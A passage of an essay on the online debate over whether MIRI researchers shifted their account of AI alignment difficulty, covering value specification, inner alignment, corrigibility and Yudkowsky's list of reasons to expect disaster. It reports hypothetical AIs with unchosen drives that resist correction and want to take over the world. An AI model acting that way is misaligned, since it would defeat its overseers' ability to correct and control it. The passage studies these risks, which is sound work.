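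The authors may have changed their emphasis in public more than they changed their minds. Bensinger more or less said so when he wrote that, in retrospect, MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that the three men would also have endorsed his account of their position in 2016, but that none of them had ever explained the relevant parts very clearly. He may be right, but that can't count for much here, because readers in 2016 couldn't be expected to know about views that nobody had written down clearly. Barnett made the same point when he said that arguments missing from MIRI's texts before 2018 were outside the scope of his post.

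The emphasis has not changed since 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers grow modern AIs instead of designing them, and that training gives them drives that nobody chose. This argument hardly depends on programmers failing to write down what people want. In another online exchange, a critic described the older position as requiring programmers to hand-code all of human value in a single attempt. A defender answered that this was one relatively small branch of the argument, and that the main branch was about limited AIs that accept correction and how hard it is to keep them that way.

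The third charge, that the authors quietly dropped their Specification claim, has the most support. After Barnett clarified what he meant by an explicit value function, Bensinger replied that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the alignment problem. Barnett then quoted Arbital's article on deference, which says that a function able to return what humans truly value "probably solves the whole problem". Barnett said this directly supported him unless the function had to be almost perfect. The article is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's reply, as are the agenda and the 2016 talk.

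Bensinger also defended the story of the broom and the cauldron as an illustration of how bizarrely difficult it is to write a simple formal description of even a small task. He said he and his colleagues had never thought of it as a prediction about whether an AI could fill a bucket. A reader called dsj remembered MIRI saying repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general-purpose AI to do simple everyday tasks without it wanting to take over the world. Soares had said in 2017 that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic", which supports dsj's account. But Soares was talking about a system that maximises a score, and GPT-4 isn't obviously such a system.

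"Quietly" is a little unfair, though. Soares said openly in the same discussion that indirection was probably the answer to most people's worries about describing goodness to a computer, and both Yudkowsky in 2004 and Arbital in 2017 had already suggested that pointing to human values might be much easier than listing them. But the three men didn't say that GPT-4 had made the specification part look easier than they had suggested, which was all Barnett wanted. In January 2025 he restated his point more modestly. Human values might or might not be simple, he argued, but developers now had an explicit and easily obtained representation of them that they could use in training. Martin Randall thought Barnett was right, but that he had dealt with only part of number 24 on Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. By Randall's count, about 42.5 reasons remained, and he wrote that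 these were still enough to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky now puts the difficulty in concepts like corrigibility and having a low impact on the world. He told gallabytes that no sane plan would put a language model's predictions of what people say about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He said the concepts worth giving an AI as goals were ones like corrigibility and low impact, which weren't in the training data because humans don't have those values. Another commenter replied that people talk about corrigibility all the time, including in that discussion, so a language model could learn what it means from them. Yudkowsky had already raised this worry in 2016, when he said researchers couldn't even write a utility function for a button that suspends the machine.
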